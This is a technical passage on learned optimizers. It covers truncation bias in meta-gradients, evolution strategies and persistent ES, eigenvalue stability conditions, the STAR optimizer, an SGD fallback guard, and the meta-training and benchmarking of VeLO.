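Metz and colleagues measured the damage from truncation by learning Adam's learning rate for a small MNIST classifier. Every run lasted 10,000 steps, and only the segment length varied. The learning rate started at 0.001, close to the best value. Short segments lowered it and made the loss worse, while segments of 1,000 or 10,000 steps raised it and improved the loss. Gradients from early in a run pointed strongly toward a higher learning rate, and later ones pointed weakly toward a lower one. With very short segments, the sum of these gradients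 was anti-correlated with the true meta-gradient, so it tended to point the wrong way.

The noisy quadratic gives the same result. The score is the loss after 500 steps, and meta-training starts from a constant step size of 0.1. The true derivative of the score with respect to the step size is about −1.8, so meta-training should raise the step size. Truncation splits the run into 100 segments of 5 steps. The final loss equals the initial loss plus the changes over all the segments, and truncation differentiates each change while treating the segment's starting weights as fixed. These 100 derivatives add up to about +0.5, so meta-training lowers the step size and settles near 0.09, although the best value for this score is 0.41.

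That is close to the 0.08 that a 5-step score would select, but the remedy is different. A more accurate slope estimate would fix the problem here, because the program is using 5-step segments to estimate the slope of the right function, the 500-step score. It wouldn't help with a 5-step score, which is the wrong function.

### Smoothing the meta-objective

Metz and colleagues replaced the jagged meta-objective $L(\theta)$ with its average over a small neighbourhood:

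$$\tilde{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[L(\theta + \epsilon)\right], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a random perturbation of the optimizer's weights and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Evolution strategies (ES) estimate the slope of this average from scores alone. In the common paired version, the program runs the optimizee once with $\theta + \epsilon$ and once with $\theta - \epsilon$, and averages

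$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\epsilon\left(L(\theta + \epsilon) - L(\theta - \epsilon)\right)$$

over many draws of $\epsilon$. If adding a perturbation gives a lower loss than subtracting it, the estimate moves $\theta$ in that direction.

ES can estimate a gradient more accurately by ignoring computed gradients. *Gradients are Not All You Need* illustrates this with a broad bowl that has a fine ripple of height 0.1. Narrowing the ripple makes its slopes steeper without limit, so gradients computed at random points become noisier. ES avoids this problem because it depends only on heights, and the ripple's height stays at 0.1. But ES needs more samples as the number of parameters grows, which is one reason to keep learned optimizers small.

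The 2018 method combined two gradient estimates, one from ES and one from backpropagating through each perturbed run and averaging the gradients. Early in meta-training, the variance of the backpropagation estimate was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of the ES estimate. Later, it was about twenty orders of magnitude higher, while the ES variance stayed about the same. Metz and colleagues weighted each estimate by the inverse of its measured variance, so the noisier one had very little influence.

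They used this method to meta-train an optimizer network with 32 hidden units and about a thousand weights. The optimizee was a three-layer convolutional network that classified images into ten classes. During 5,000 updates to $\theta$, they lengthened the unrolls from 50 steps to 10,000, the full length of a run. On most of 100 tasks with new image classes, the optimizer had a lower average loss than Adam with eight tuned constants. It also trained in less wall-clock time. These tasks all used the architecture from meta-training. The optimizer also reduced the loss on a six-layer network for handwritten digits, although generalization was not the aim.

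The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. Fixed unrolls of 10 or 100 steps converged poorly, and fixed unrolls of 1,000 steps gave results that varied widely between random seeds. The combined estimate was more stable than either estimate alone. The optimizer did nearly as well without the step number as an input, so for this task at least, the way of estimating meta-gradients mattered more than that input.

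Smoothing doesn't remove truncation bias, however. ES gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the smoothed score over a complete run, but on a short segment it leaves out later effects, just as backpropagation does. The 2018 method reduced this error by lengthening the unrolls, which made each update to $\theta$ require a lot of computation.

### Persistent evolution strategies

Vicol and colleagues developed persistent evolution strategies (PES), which updates $\theta$ after every short segment without ignoring later effects. Its code differs from that of ES on segments by only a few lines.

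Suppose a run has $S$ segments and the score is the sum of their losses, $L = L_1 + \dots + L_S$. (A score that counts only the final loss also fits, as a sum of changes in loss.) The derivation begins by giving each segment its own copy of the optimizer's weights, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S$. All the copies have the same value, but the notation now separates the effect of using $\theta$ early from the effect of using it late. The full meta-gradient is the sum over copies:

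$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sum_{\tau=1}^{S} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_\tau}$$

Next, perturb every copy independently, with $\epsilon_\tau$ for segment $\tau$, and estimate each term by ES. Adding up the estimates gives

$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{\tau=1}^{S} \epsilon_\tau\right)\left(\sum_{s=1}^{S} L_s\right)\right]$$

Multiplying this out produces a term $\epsilon_\tau L_s$ for every pair of segments. The loss in segment $s$ can't depend on a perturbation from a later segment, and perturbations average zero, so every term with $\tau > s$ vanishes on average. What remains is

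$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s=1}^{S} \xi_s L_s\right], \qquad \xi_s = \epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_s$$

Here $\xi_s$ is a running total of perturbations, unrelated to the noise in the quadratic example. The program can compute the contribution of segment $s$ as soon as the segment ends, because the contribution depends only on the segment's loss and the running total.

With two segments, truncated ES averages $\epsilon_1 L_1 + \epsilon_2 L_2$, and PES averages $\epsilon_1 L_1 + (\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2) L_2$. The additional term, $\epsilon_1 L_2$, measures how a change to the optimizer in the first segment affects the loss in the second. Truncated ES is biased because it omits this term. The term is only meaningful if the effects of $\epsilon_1$ carry over into the second segment, so PES keeps a separate copy of the optimizee for each perturbed run and continues training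 it across segments, whereas truncated ES starts every segment from one shared state.

Vicol and colleagues checked the method on a one-parameter problem in which short segments give the meta-gradient the wrong sign. Truncated backpropagation failed with segments of 1 and 10 steps, while PES with a thousand perturbed runs performed almost identically to an exact method. They then used the 2018 design to meta-train an optimizer for a small CIFAR-10 classifier, splitting each 1,000-step run into segments of 4 steps. PES reached a lower loss than truncated ES, and its results varied less across starting values of $\theta$.

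The estimate is unbiased only for the gradient of a smoothed objective, which equals the true gradient when the loss is quadratic. The derivation also assumes that $\theta$ stays the same throughout a run, but in practice $\theta$ changes after every segment, so the optimizee's weights and the running total partly reflect older values. Vicol and colleagues call this hysteresis and suggest small meta-training steps to limit it.

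PES can also be noisy, because the running total grows with each segment. On a small text-prediction network, dividing a 10,000-character sequence into more segments first lowered the variance of the estimate, then raised it in proportion to the number of segments. Adding an analytic gradient from the latest segment cut the variance by a factor of 10 to 100, but this works only when the program can differentiate the loss.

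### Right for N steps, silent about 10N

Even an exact meta-gradient for runs of $N$ steps carries no information about runs of $10N$, because the score excludes the later losses. In the noisy quadratic, an exact meta-gradient for 500-step runs leads to a constant step size of about 0.41, but the best constant for 5,000 steps is about 0.07. The longer run gives the flat direction time to converge at the smaller step size, and most of the remaining loss comes from noise in the steep direction. An optimizer that keeps 0.41 ends the longer run with about six times the loss it could have reached. So a horizon that is too short can also leave the step size too large if the rule cannot reduce it later.

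Another experiment by Vicol and colleagues has the same limit. They tuned the learning-rate schedule that Wu and colleagues had used for MNIST, with runs of 5,000 steps split into segments of 10 or 100 steps. Truncated ES converged to a poor schedule. PES found the right one, but only for runs of 5,000 steps. Wu and colleagues had found that schedules tuned over shorter horizons generally did better at first and then fell behind those tuned over longer ones.

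VeLO's developers avoided truncation by computing ES estimates on full-length runs. Smaller projects often draw the run length $N$ from a log-uniform distribution, which makes a run of 100 to 200 steps as likely as one of 1,000 to 2,000. Huang and colleagues, who still used PES with 50-step segments in 2026, argue that starting every run from random weights also biases meta-training toward early steps. The optimizer keeps training on the start of a run after it has learned to handle it, and trains too little on the later steps, where errors have accumulated. Huang and colleagues' method restarts some runs from saved states from later in a run, and they show that the PES estimates remain unbiased with these restarts.

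## Why learned update rules become unstable, 2020 to 2022

A learned optimizer's inputs depend partly on its own earlier updates. Each update changes the optimizee's weights, and the gradient at the new weights feeds into the next update. After a bad step, the optimizer has to continue from the resulting weights, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph still receives the next one unaltered.

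Huang and colleagues write the resulting drift as a sum. Let $\epsilon_n$ be the error in the update at step $n$, and let $\phi^m_*$ be the weights that an error-free run would have reached by step $m$. Then

$$\phi^m - \phi^m_* \approx \sum_{n=0}^{m-1} C_{n,m}\,\epsilon_n$$

where $C_{n,m}$ describes how an error at step $n$ carries through to step $m$. Suppose every update is off by 0.001. If each later step shrinks the existing errors by 1%, the total levels off at 0.1. If each later step stretches them by 1%, the total passes 2,000 by step 1,000. (The same kind of stretching produces the exploding meta-gradients that Metz and colleagues described in 2018, but those are a problem for meta-training, and a frozen optimizer computes no meta-gradients.)

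The errors can also grow, because drift can lead to weights and gradient histories that never occurred in meta-training, and the optimizer was not trained to produce sensible updates for them. Adam is more predictable in these cases, since its steps rarely exceed its learning rate by much.

A learned optimizer can become unstable even on its own meta-training task. In *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022) meta-trained the 2016 LSTM on 100-step runs of a small digit classifier, then used it to train the same classifier for much longer. The classifier at first learned faster than it did with conventional optimizers, but after about 1,000 steps its loss began to climb. The architecture and data hadn't changed, and this LSTM doesn't receive the step number as an input, but its own updates had produced a state that was new to it. In experiments for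 VeLO, Metz and colleagues also ran learned optimizers past their meta-trained run lengths. Training went well on some tasks, but on others the loss rose and fell in a way that suggested instability.

### What six thousand tasks fixed

If unfamiliar states cause the instability, meta-training on a broader set of tasks should help by making more states familiar. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* meta-trained an optimizer on about 6,000 tasks, including image classifiers, language models, generative models and simple test functions. The optimizer was a hierarchy like the one from 2017, with an LSTM for each block of weights and a small network for each weight. It also received the loss on held-out data every ten steps. Meta-training ran on 1,024 multi-core machines, first with unrolls of a few hundred steps and then with methods that accounted for whole runs of 10,000 steps.

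The researchers compared the learned optimizer with tuned conventional optimizers on 100 held-out tasks from the meta-training distribution. The losses below are normalized, and lower is better.

| Optimizer | Runs per task | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | 1 | 0.113 | 0.029 |
| Adam, best learning rate | 14 | 0.152 | 0.063 |
| NAdamW, best of 10 settings | 10 | 0.086 | 0.039 |
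| NAdamW, best of 1,000 settings | 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.030 |

On the median task, the learned optimizer did as well in one run as NAdamW did with a thousand attempts. But its mean loss was more than twice NAdamW's, so it must have done much worse on a minority of tasks.

Results outside the meta-training distribution were also uneven. The optimizer trained a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10 about as well as tuned Adam, but did slightly worse than Adam on a 35-layer network trained on shrunken ImageNet photographs. In another test, the researchers used it to meta-train new learned optimizers from scratch, a task unlike any in its meta-training set. It kept pace with Adam for 10,000 steps, the length of the longest runs in its own meta-training, and then diverged. Even the first 10,000 steps worked only because the researchers clipped every meta-gradient to between −0.1 and 0.1. So the large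 task set helped the optimizer handle a very different problem, but didn't keep it stable in runs longer than those in its meta-training.

Some of the optimizer's stability came from fixed, hand-written parts that clipped its normalized inputs and multiplied its outputs by small constants. Without those constants, the updates were so large that training became chaotic.

### The eigenvalue condition

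Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein looked for ways to design stability into the rule from the start. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* begins with the noisy quadratic, where the gradient is $H(\phi^t - \xi_t)$, $H$ is the matrix of curvatures and $\xi_t$ is the random position of the minimum. The update has two parts:

$$\phi^{t+1} = \phi^t - (\alpha I + P)\,H(\phi^t - \xi_t)$$

The number $\alpha$ is the step size of ordinary gradient descent, and the matrix $P$ stands in for the learned part. A real learned optimizer is a nonlinear network with a memory, so a fixed matrix is a drastic simplification. It does make the feedback loop explicit. Collecting terms gives

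$$\phi^{t+1} = A\phi^t + (I - A)\,\xi_t, \qquad A = I - (\alpha I + P)H$$

Over $t$ steps, the loop multiplies the starting weights by $A$ a total of $t$ times. The eigenvalues of $A$ are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks particular directions, so the loop is stable if the largest of them in magnitude is below 1:

$$\rho(A) = \max_i |\lambda_i(A)| < 1$$

If $\rho(A)$ is below 1, the effect of the starting point dies away, and the average loss stays finite however long the run. If $\rho(A)$ exceeds 1, the loss grows without limit. With a single weight and no learned part, the condition $\rho(A) < 1$ is the earlier requirement that $1 - \theta h$ lie between −1 and 1.

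Gradient descent on a bowl can break this condition only by taking steps that are too long, because its average step always points downhill. A free-form $P$ can also point uphill in some direction. For a symmetric $P$, two bounds are enough to keep $\rho(A)$ from exceeding 1:

$$-\alpha \le \lambda_{\min}(P), \qquad \lambda_{\max}(P) \le \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}(H)} - \alpha$$

The first limits how strongly the learned part may climb, and the second limits how far it may step. (The theorem also admits some asymmetric matrices, but the proof uses a property that only symmetric ones are sure to have.)

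A violation of the first bound can be hard to notice in a short run. For example, if the learned part has the value −0.05 in a flat direction with curvature 0.1, then, ignoring noise, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1.005. Adding gradient descent with $\alpha = 0.1$ changes that factor to 0.995.

| Steps | Distance, learned part alone | Distance with $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
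| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 147 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 | 21,500 | 0.00004 |

If this direction accounts for 1% of the initial loss, its contribution grows to only 2.7% of the initial loss after 100 steps, and progress elsewhere can easily hide the increase. Meta-training on 100-step runs would therefore have penalized this growth very little. After 2,000 steps, the direction contributes over four million times the initial loss.

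The added hand-designed descent term protects against climbing, but the learned part must then be smaller to stay under the second bound. In a steep direction with curvature 10, a learned part of 0.15 is stable by itself, with a factor of −0.5. Adding the descent term with $\alpha = 0.1$ changes the factor to −1.5, and the run diverges.

Stability in this sense is a minimum requirement, since a stable rule can still be slow. The analysis also assumes constant curvature, although curvature changes in real training. It leaves out momentum and other forms of memory, and Harrison and colleagues consider including them a main direction for future work.

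### The STAR optimizer

The researchers applied these results to the 197-weight optimizer described earlier and called the new version STAR, for "stabilized through ample regularization". Its update is

$$U = \beta_1\, s\, e^{\beta_2 m_s} + \beta_3\, \frac{d}{v}\, e^{\beta_4 m_d}$$

The first term is a hand-designed step $s$, which combines Adam with AggMo, a method that keeps momentum over several timescales. The second is the free-form term, which has a learned direction $d$. The small network also outputs the two magnitudes $m_s$ and $m_d$. The $\beta$s are constants, all set to 0.001 in the experiments, and $v$ is a running estimate of gradient size.

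The hand-designed step provides the downhill bias that the first bound requires. Learning the step's magnitude adds only five weights and lets the optimizer shorten the step late in a run. The free-form term could in theory have the same effect by cancelling part of the hand-designed step, but any error in the cancellation would leave an unwanted remainder.

The second remedy is weight decay on the optimizer's own weights during meta-training, which pulls them toward zero. Smaller weights produce smaller free-form updates, which helps satisfy the second bound. Harrison and colleagues preferred this to penalizing large outputs, because an output penalty acts only on inputs that occur in meta-training, while small weights limit the response to any input of reasonable size.

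The third, called preconditioning, is to divide the free-form output by $v$, much as Adam divides its steps. In the idealized analysis, this means dividing by the square root of the curvature. The upper limit on the learned part then becomes $2/\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(H)} - \alpha$, which is looser whenever the largest curvature exceeds 1. In the steep direction above, the factor of −1.5 becomes about 0.21, and the run converges. But preconditioning can't correct a step in the wrong direction. In the flat direction, without the descent term, it would raise the factor from 1.005 to about 1.016 and speed up the divergence.

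STAR also made meta-training easier. On a two-weight quadratic, a well-chosen $\alpha$ brought the learned part close to its best value in under 1,000 meta-training updates. With a poorly chosen $\alpha$, meta-training took up to a hundred times as long or failed.

### How far STAR generalized

Harrison and colleagues meta-trained STAR on one task at a time, in runs of 2,000 steps. The tasks were training a clothing-image classifier with two hidden layers of 128 units and training a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. When they continued training past 2,000 steps, the original 197-weight optimizer diverged. STAR remained stable for almost a hundred times that many steps, and it performed no worse within the first 2,000.

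They then took the version meta-trained only on the clothing classifier and tested it on 16 other tasks. The task most unlike the classifier was training a five-layer transformer language model with 175 times as many weights for five times as many steps. On this model and three others featured in the paper, the original optimizer diverged while STAR continued to reduce the loss. STAR performed about as well as Adam with a tuned learning rate, and much better on one image classifier.

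Those comparisons are for the right amount of weight decay, and the best amount varied. Values of 0.1 to 0.5 generally worked, while 1.0 damped the updates too much. A user with a new task wouldn't know the best value in advance, and changing it requires meta-training again. Results also varied with the random seed, and bad runs often diverged or oscillated at a high loss.

Removing the hand-designed step from STAR slowed meta-training and generally produced a worse optimizer, although on the clothing task the optimizer ended up about as good. STAR's preconditioning improved scores on the meta-training tasks but had mixed effects on new ones.

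### A guard with a fallback

Vítků and colleagues left the learned optimizer unchanged and added a guard that compares it with SGD. The guard makes two copies of the optimizee's current weights and trains one with the learned optimizer and the other with SGD, for ten steps on the same batches. It then measures both losses on ten new batches, keeps the copy with the lower loss and starts again. Each trial lasts ten steps because this learned optimizer often raises the loss at first, so a comparison after one step would reject it too soon.

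An earlier guard, from *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (2020), tests a proposed update by applying the fallback method to it and measuring how far the weights then move. This takes an extra gradient computation after each proposal, whereas the newer guard's two copies can train in parallel.

Whichever copy the guard keeps, its loss is no higher than SGD would have reached from the same weights. The convergence proof uses this to show that if SGD is certain to reach the minimum, the guarded optimizer is too. The theorem covers smooth, strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum. It requires a suitable step size for the fallback, which must also shrink over time if the gradients are noisy. A footnote extends the claim to local minima of other losses, but the proof relies on strong convexity, which neural network losses generally lack. The proof also assumes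 that the two losses are compared exactly, while ten batches provide only an estimate.

That estimate can fail near a minimum, where the two losses may differ by less than the noise. The guard then switches back and forth and often accepts bad updates. On one convolutional digit classifier, the guarded run diverged after about 100,000 steps. In three other experiments, the researchers removed late instability by raising the number of test batches to 2,000 and the trial length to 2,000 or 5,000 steps. With these settings, the guard checks the learned optimizer much less often, and each rejected trial wastes thousands of steps.

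Even when the guard works, it requires much more computation and memory. For every ten steps it keeps, it computes about twenty gradients and another twenty loss values. It also stores two copies of the weights. The fallback needs tuning too. An early version with too high a learning rate made guarded training diverge on convolutional networks.

### Is this just the hand-designed optimizer again?

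On convolutional networks, the guard worked only by falling back on SGD, a hand-designed optimizer, because the learned optimizer diverged almost immediately. The guard performed about as well as SGD alone but required roughly twice the computation, and Adam alone often did better in long runs. Using Adam as the fallback improved the guard's results considerably on one task, but the guard's convergence guarantee holds only if the fallback optimizer also has one.

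The objection doesn't explain the guard's best result. On a small classifier trained to separate points on two spirals, SGD got stuck at a poor solution, and Adam was stuck there for a very long time. The learned optimizer got past it, and after 50,000 steps the guarded combination was well ahead of both the learned optimizer and SGD. But switching can also do lasting harm. Wang, Kirsch and colleagues, in *Continually Adapting Optimizers Improve Meta-Generalization*, warn that a guard may leave the learned optimizer incompatible with the rest of the run, and they propose to keep adapting it to the current task.

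Harrison and colleagues tested STAR more directly by building a version with the hand-designed step and its learned magnitude but no free-form term. On almost all of the new tasks, both this version and STAR were more stable than the original 197-weight optimizer. Neither was consistently better than the other, though STAR was substantially better on some tasks. Much of the stability therefore seems to come from the hand-designed step, while the free-form term sometimes improves performance.

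A hand-designed optimizer can also help when it is used only during meta-training. Huang and colleagues use one as a teacher. At first it makes all the updates, and the learned optimizer imitates their direction and size. The teacher's share of the updates then falls gradually to zero.

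## How VeLO was meta-trained, 2022

Metz and colleagues relied on scale to meta-train VeLO, using about a thousand times as many tasks as for the 2020 optimizer and a hundred times the computation. VeLO has no hand-designed step like STAR's, although the two optimizers share three developers. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an outside analysis, describes VeLO as the largest attempt up to then to train a general-purpose optimizer.

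### One network generates the weights of another

VeLO's per-weight network has two hidden layers of four units each. The developers found that a network this small can do very well on one task but lacks the capacity to handle many. In the hierarchical optimizers of 2017 and 2020, per-block networks passed extra inputs to the per-weight networks. These inputs slow a per-weight network, and one this small can't make much use of them.

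In VeLO, the upper level generates the lower network's weights. One copy of an LSTM with 512 units runs for each block of optimizee weights. At every step it outputs a set of coefficients $c_k$, which mix a bank of weight sets $W_k$ found in meta-training:

$$W \propto \sum_k c_k W_k$$

$W$ then serves as the per-weight network for that block. The update rule can therefore differ between layers and change during a run without a larger network, even though the LSTM and the bank are frozen after meta-training.

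The paper prints the resulting change to a block's weights $p$ as

$$\Delta p = 0.001\, d\, e^{0.001\, c_{\text{lr}}}\, \lVert p \rVert_2$$

where $d$ comes from the per-weight network and $c_{\text{lr}}$ is a step-size signal from the LSTM. (The text mentions a magnitude output as well, which the printed formula omits.) The last factor is the overall size of the block's weights. If those weights are ten times larger, the same network outputs produce a step ten times longer.

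Two of the LSTM's inputs matter most for how VeLO behaves outside its range. One is the fraction of the run already completed. For a run of $T$ steps, the LSTM receives nine numbers of the form

$$\tanh\left(10\left(\tfrac{t}{T} - s\right)\right)$$

with $s$ between 0.03 and 1.1. Each is a soft switch that moves from −1 to 1 as the run passes the fraction $s$. Halfway through, the switch at 0.4 reads 0.76 and the switch at 0.6 reads −0.76. The user has to supply $T$ before the run starts, so VeLO has one setting left even though its developers describe it as free of hyperparameters. In the two examples they show, the loss drops steeply just before step $T$, wherever the user has placed it.

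VeLO also receives the optimizee's training loss. It keeps running averages of the loss over ten timescales and converts them into values near −1 when the loss is falling, 0 when it is flat and 1 when it is diverging, regardless of the loss's units. To test whether this input affects VeLO's behavior, the developers trained an image classifier and gave VeLO the loss on held-out data instead. Once the classifier began to overfit, VeLO took smaller steps and the overfitting slowed, although meta-training had not involved held-out loss. This result, from a single task, suggests that VeLO can respond to a rising loss, whereas the 2016 LSTM did not receive the loss as an input.

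The remaining inputs are mostly statistics of the block's recent gradients, on a clipped logarithmic scale. The blocks also share a summary of their inputs, so the update to one layer can depend on gradient statistics from another.

On a TPU, VeLO takes about 46 times as long per weight as plain SGD, which does almost no computation per weight. A larger LSTM would add only a fixed amount of time to each step, since it runs once per block.

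### The score and how tasks share it

VeLO's meta-objective is the training loss at the end of the run, measured on extra batches of data. The developers estimated meta-gradients with evolution strategies (ES) on complete runs. Both runs in each perturbed pair used the same starting weights and batches to minimize the effect of chance on the difference between their scores. Persistent evolution strategies (PES) would have needed less computation per update, but the developers chose complete runs because they were simpler, suited a final-loss objective and required less communication between machines.

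A language model and an image autoencoder have losses on unrelated scales, so some tasks could dominate a plain average of meta-gradients. To prevent this, Metz and colleagues rescaled each task's meta-gradient to length 1 before averaging. They acknowledge that this leaves no well-defined meta-objective, and that the average can point uphill when the estimates are noisy. Suppose three estimates of the slope for one parameter are 1, 1 and −8. Their mean is −2, but after rescaling they become 1, 1 and −1, with a mean of +1/3. A rare run that goes very badly therefore can't dominate an update. That probably steadied meta-training, but it also weakened the pressure to avoid such runs. Metz and colleagues report that the method worked well in practice and that rescaling the losses by hand gave worse results.

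### What the meta-training distribution contained

No standard collection of training tasks exists, so a program generated them from nine families. Each draw fixed the dataset and the sizes within these ranges:

| Family | Width | Depth | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected image classifiers | 8–128 units | 0–4 layers | 4–512 |
| Convolutional image classifiers | 4–64 | 0–3 layers | 4–512 |
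| Autoencoders, which compress and rebuild images | 8–128 | 0–4 layers | 4–512 |
| Variational autoencoders, a probabilistic version | 4–128 | 0–4 layers in each half | 4–512 |
| Residual networks (image classifiers with shortcut connections) | 8–256 at the base | 4 stages of up to 10 blocks | 4–256 |
| Recurrent language models | 8–256 | not listed | 4–512 |
| Transformer language models | 8–128 attention heads | 1–8 layers | 4–512 |
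| Vision transformers | 1–16 attention heads | 1–16 layers | 4–256 |
| Small learned optimizers | 2–512 | 1–4 layers | 1–8 |

The program drew most sizes on a logarithmic scale, so half of the fully connected classifiers had fewer than 32 units per layer. Even a classifier with four layers of 128 units, trained on full-size CIFAR-10 images, has only about 444,000 weights.

The images came from MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet shrunk to 16×16 pixels. The text came from Wikipedia and the One Billion Word Benchmark, in sequences of at most 512 characters or word pieces. For several families, the program also drew the activation function from a list of eleven, including sine and cosine, so meta-training routinely included the kind of change that had made the 2016 LSTM fail. The starting weights were always random. No tasks involved graph networks, speech models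 or reinforcement learning.

The table overstates the size of the tasks, because the program also capped how long one training step could take. For each task it picked a limit of 20, 100, 400 or 1,000 microseconds, most often 20. The printed probabilities add up to 1.1, so the exact shares are unclear. Preparing a candidate task to run could take minutes, so the developers timed about 10,000 tasks and trained small networks to predict the run time of new ones from their descriptions.

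Under the 20-microsecond limit, the program used only fully connected and convolutional classifiers, the two kinds of autoencoder, and vision transformers. Language models, residual networks and learned optimizers could appear only under the looser limits, which also allowed the other five families. With this recipe, language models made up at most a tenth of the tasks, though later phases of meta-training moved toward larger problems. Few tasks had even 25 million weights, so a transformer with hundreds of millions is far outside the distribution, even though transformers are one of its families.

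The program then altered many of the tasks to add variety. Most often, it rescaled the weights, a technique Lv and colleagues had introduced. It did this in five of every seven tasks, using one factor for the whole network or a separate factor for each block or weight. The widest range of factors was 0.001 to 1,000. The program cut the batch size in a fifth of tasks and lowered the numerical precision in a fifth. Less often, it delayed gradients by up to eight steps, as can happen when many machines train one model, or replaced them with rough ES estimates.

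### Four phases of a single run

Meta-training VeLO took about a month and used more than 4,000 TPU chips at its peak. Moudgil and colleagues estimate that the total, 4,000 TPU-months, was roughly ten times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. VeLO's meta-training ran on otherwise idle chips across Google's data centres, and the tasks were so small that they used less than 10% of the chips' matrix-unit capacity.

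Metz and colleagues had the resources to train only one model at full scale, and they changed its settings as they went, so no controlled comparison shows which of the full-scale choices mattered. They call the procedure "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated".

The first phase lasted about 17 days and used the smallest tasks, with 131,072 of them in each update of $\theta$. Run lengths were spread logarithmically from 200 to 20,000 steps, so half of the runs were shorter than 2,000. During this phase the developers noticed meta-overfitting, meaning that gains on the meta-training tasks did not carry over to the evaluation tasks. The 197-weight optimizer had shown the same pattern on a single clothing classifier. VeLO showed it despite a huge supply of generated tasks, presumably because they were all small in similar ways.

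For the second phase, the developers switched to mid-sized tasks, which were closer to realistic ones, and reduced the batch to 40,960 tasks. Some of the 67 quick, hand-designed tasks they used for evaluation then began to diverge. This showed up in the worst results, while typical results still looked good. The developers went back to an earlier checkpoint, doubled the batch to 81,920 and continued training as phase three. The larger batch suggests that they suspected noisy meta-gradients, but they didn't test that explanation separately. A fourth phase extended the longest runs to 200,000 steps.

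VeLO's developers often judged progress by the tenth percentile of performance across the evaluation tasks rather than the average. They had found that an optimizer that performed acceptably on all tasks tended to generalize better to larger problems than one that was extremely fast on a few.

Starting with short runs and lengthening them was also a way to save computation. The computation needed for a complete-run meta-gradient is proportional to the run's length, so a 200-step run needs a tenth as much as a 2,000-step run, at the risk of short-horizon bias. In a smaller experiment, Metz and colleagues meta-trained optimizers for 2,000-step runs in three ways. One used 2,000-step runs throughout, and the other two lengthened the runs gradually on different schedules. Both gradual schedules reached good performance with less computation. Bias from the early short runs can fade because meta-training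 ends at the target length.

### VeLOdrome

The developers tested the finished optimizer on VeLOdrome, a benchmark they built from 83 tasks that each train in under an hour on one chip. The tasks resemble those used in meta-training but have more conventional settings. They cover image classifiers, autoencoders and language models, including residual networks and transformers.

Since the losses aren't comparable across tasks, Metz and colleagues converted each result into a speed-up over Adam:

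$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{steps tuned Adam needs to reach VeLO's final loss}}{10{,}000}$$

VeLO trains for 10,000 steps. If Adam needs 40,000 steps to reach the same training loss, the speed-up is 4. The developers ran Adam for 300,000 steps at learning rates spaced by half powers of ten, averaged each over five random seeds and took the lowest smoothed loss at every step. Because the Adam runs were 30 times as long as VeLO's, the measured speed-up can't exceed 30.

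VeLO ran once on each of the 83 tasks and was faster than Adam on all of them. It was more than 4 times faster on about half of them and more than 16 times faster on over 14%. It also beat the best of a thousand NAdamW settings on more than 85% of tasks. Its worst result relative to the other optimizers was second place, on an LSTM language model with a large vocabulary.

The speed-up is measured in steps, not time. If a VeLO step takes twice as long as an Adam step on some small model, a fourfold speed-up in steps is only a twofold speed-up in time. Adam's learning rate also stays constant in this comparison, while VeLO can shrink its steps near the end of training, which can produce a large speed-up by itself. In the earlier noisy quadratic, ordinary SGD with the schedule that cut the step size for the last 20 of 500 steps reached a loss that the best constant step size needs about 1,940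 steps to reach, a speed-up of nearly 4.

NAdamW's settings did include a decaying learning rate, so the comparison with it is the more impressive result. When Metz and colleagues recalculated the speed-up with versions of Adam that had a decaying learning rate among the baselines, the median fell from 3.25 to 2.18, in summary tables that evidently cover a wider set of 109 tasks.

The developers built up VeLOdrome's tasks over time as a tool for judging their optimizers and monitored some of them during meta-training, so it was not an untouched test set either. Its 83 tasks also leave out training other learned optimizers and training with ES gradients, both of which VeLO encountered in meta-training. The wider set includes both, and VeLO performed poorly on them. At the fifth percentile of the wider set, VeLO's speed-up was 0.03, so tuned Adam needed only about 300 steps to match what VeLO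 reached in 10,000.

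## VeLO on larger models and unfamiliar tasks

Metz and colleagues also tested VeLO on models much larger than those it was meta-trained on, and on kinds of model that were not used in meta-training. They estimated that VeLO worked well on 90 to 95% of the tasks they tried. They mostly compared training loss.

### Unfamiliar models that VeLO trained well

Several of the successes were on model families absent from meta-training. VeLO was tested on two neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which learn a three-dimensional scene from photographs and can then draw it from new angles, and two MLP-Mixers, which classify images using only fully connected layers. On all four, a single run of VeLO beat conventional optimizers with tuned learning rates and did about as well as the best of a thousand NAdamW settings.

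VeLO also reached a lower training loss than the usual SGD schedule on Faster R-CNN, a network that finds and labels objects in photographs. In distillation, where a small network learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs, VeLO beat the published baseline at every run length. For the longer distillation runs, the developers raised the batch size to about 65,000 images to keep the number of steps within VeLO's range. VeLO did about as well as hand-tuned Adam on a decision transformer, a 200-million-parameter model that learned to play 46 Atari games by predicting recorded sequences of images, scores and moves.

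The developers then turned to six workloads from MLCommons, an industry group that runs machine-learning benchmarks. All six are much larger than VeLO's meta-training tasks. The Adam baseline had a warm-up and a decaying learning rate, and its 20 random trials drew the learning rate and weight decay from ranges chosen by the MLCommons organizers. VeLO matched or beat the best of these trials on five of the six workloads:

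| Workload | VeLO's training loss | VeLO on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Better than Adam | Much better |
| ResNet-50 image classifier, ImageNet | About equal | Much worse |
| German–English translation | Better | About equal |
| DeepSpeech speech recognizer | Better | Much better |
| Conformer speech recognizer | About equal | About equal |

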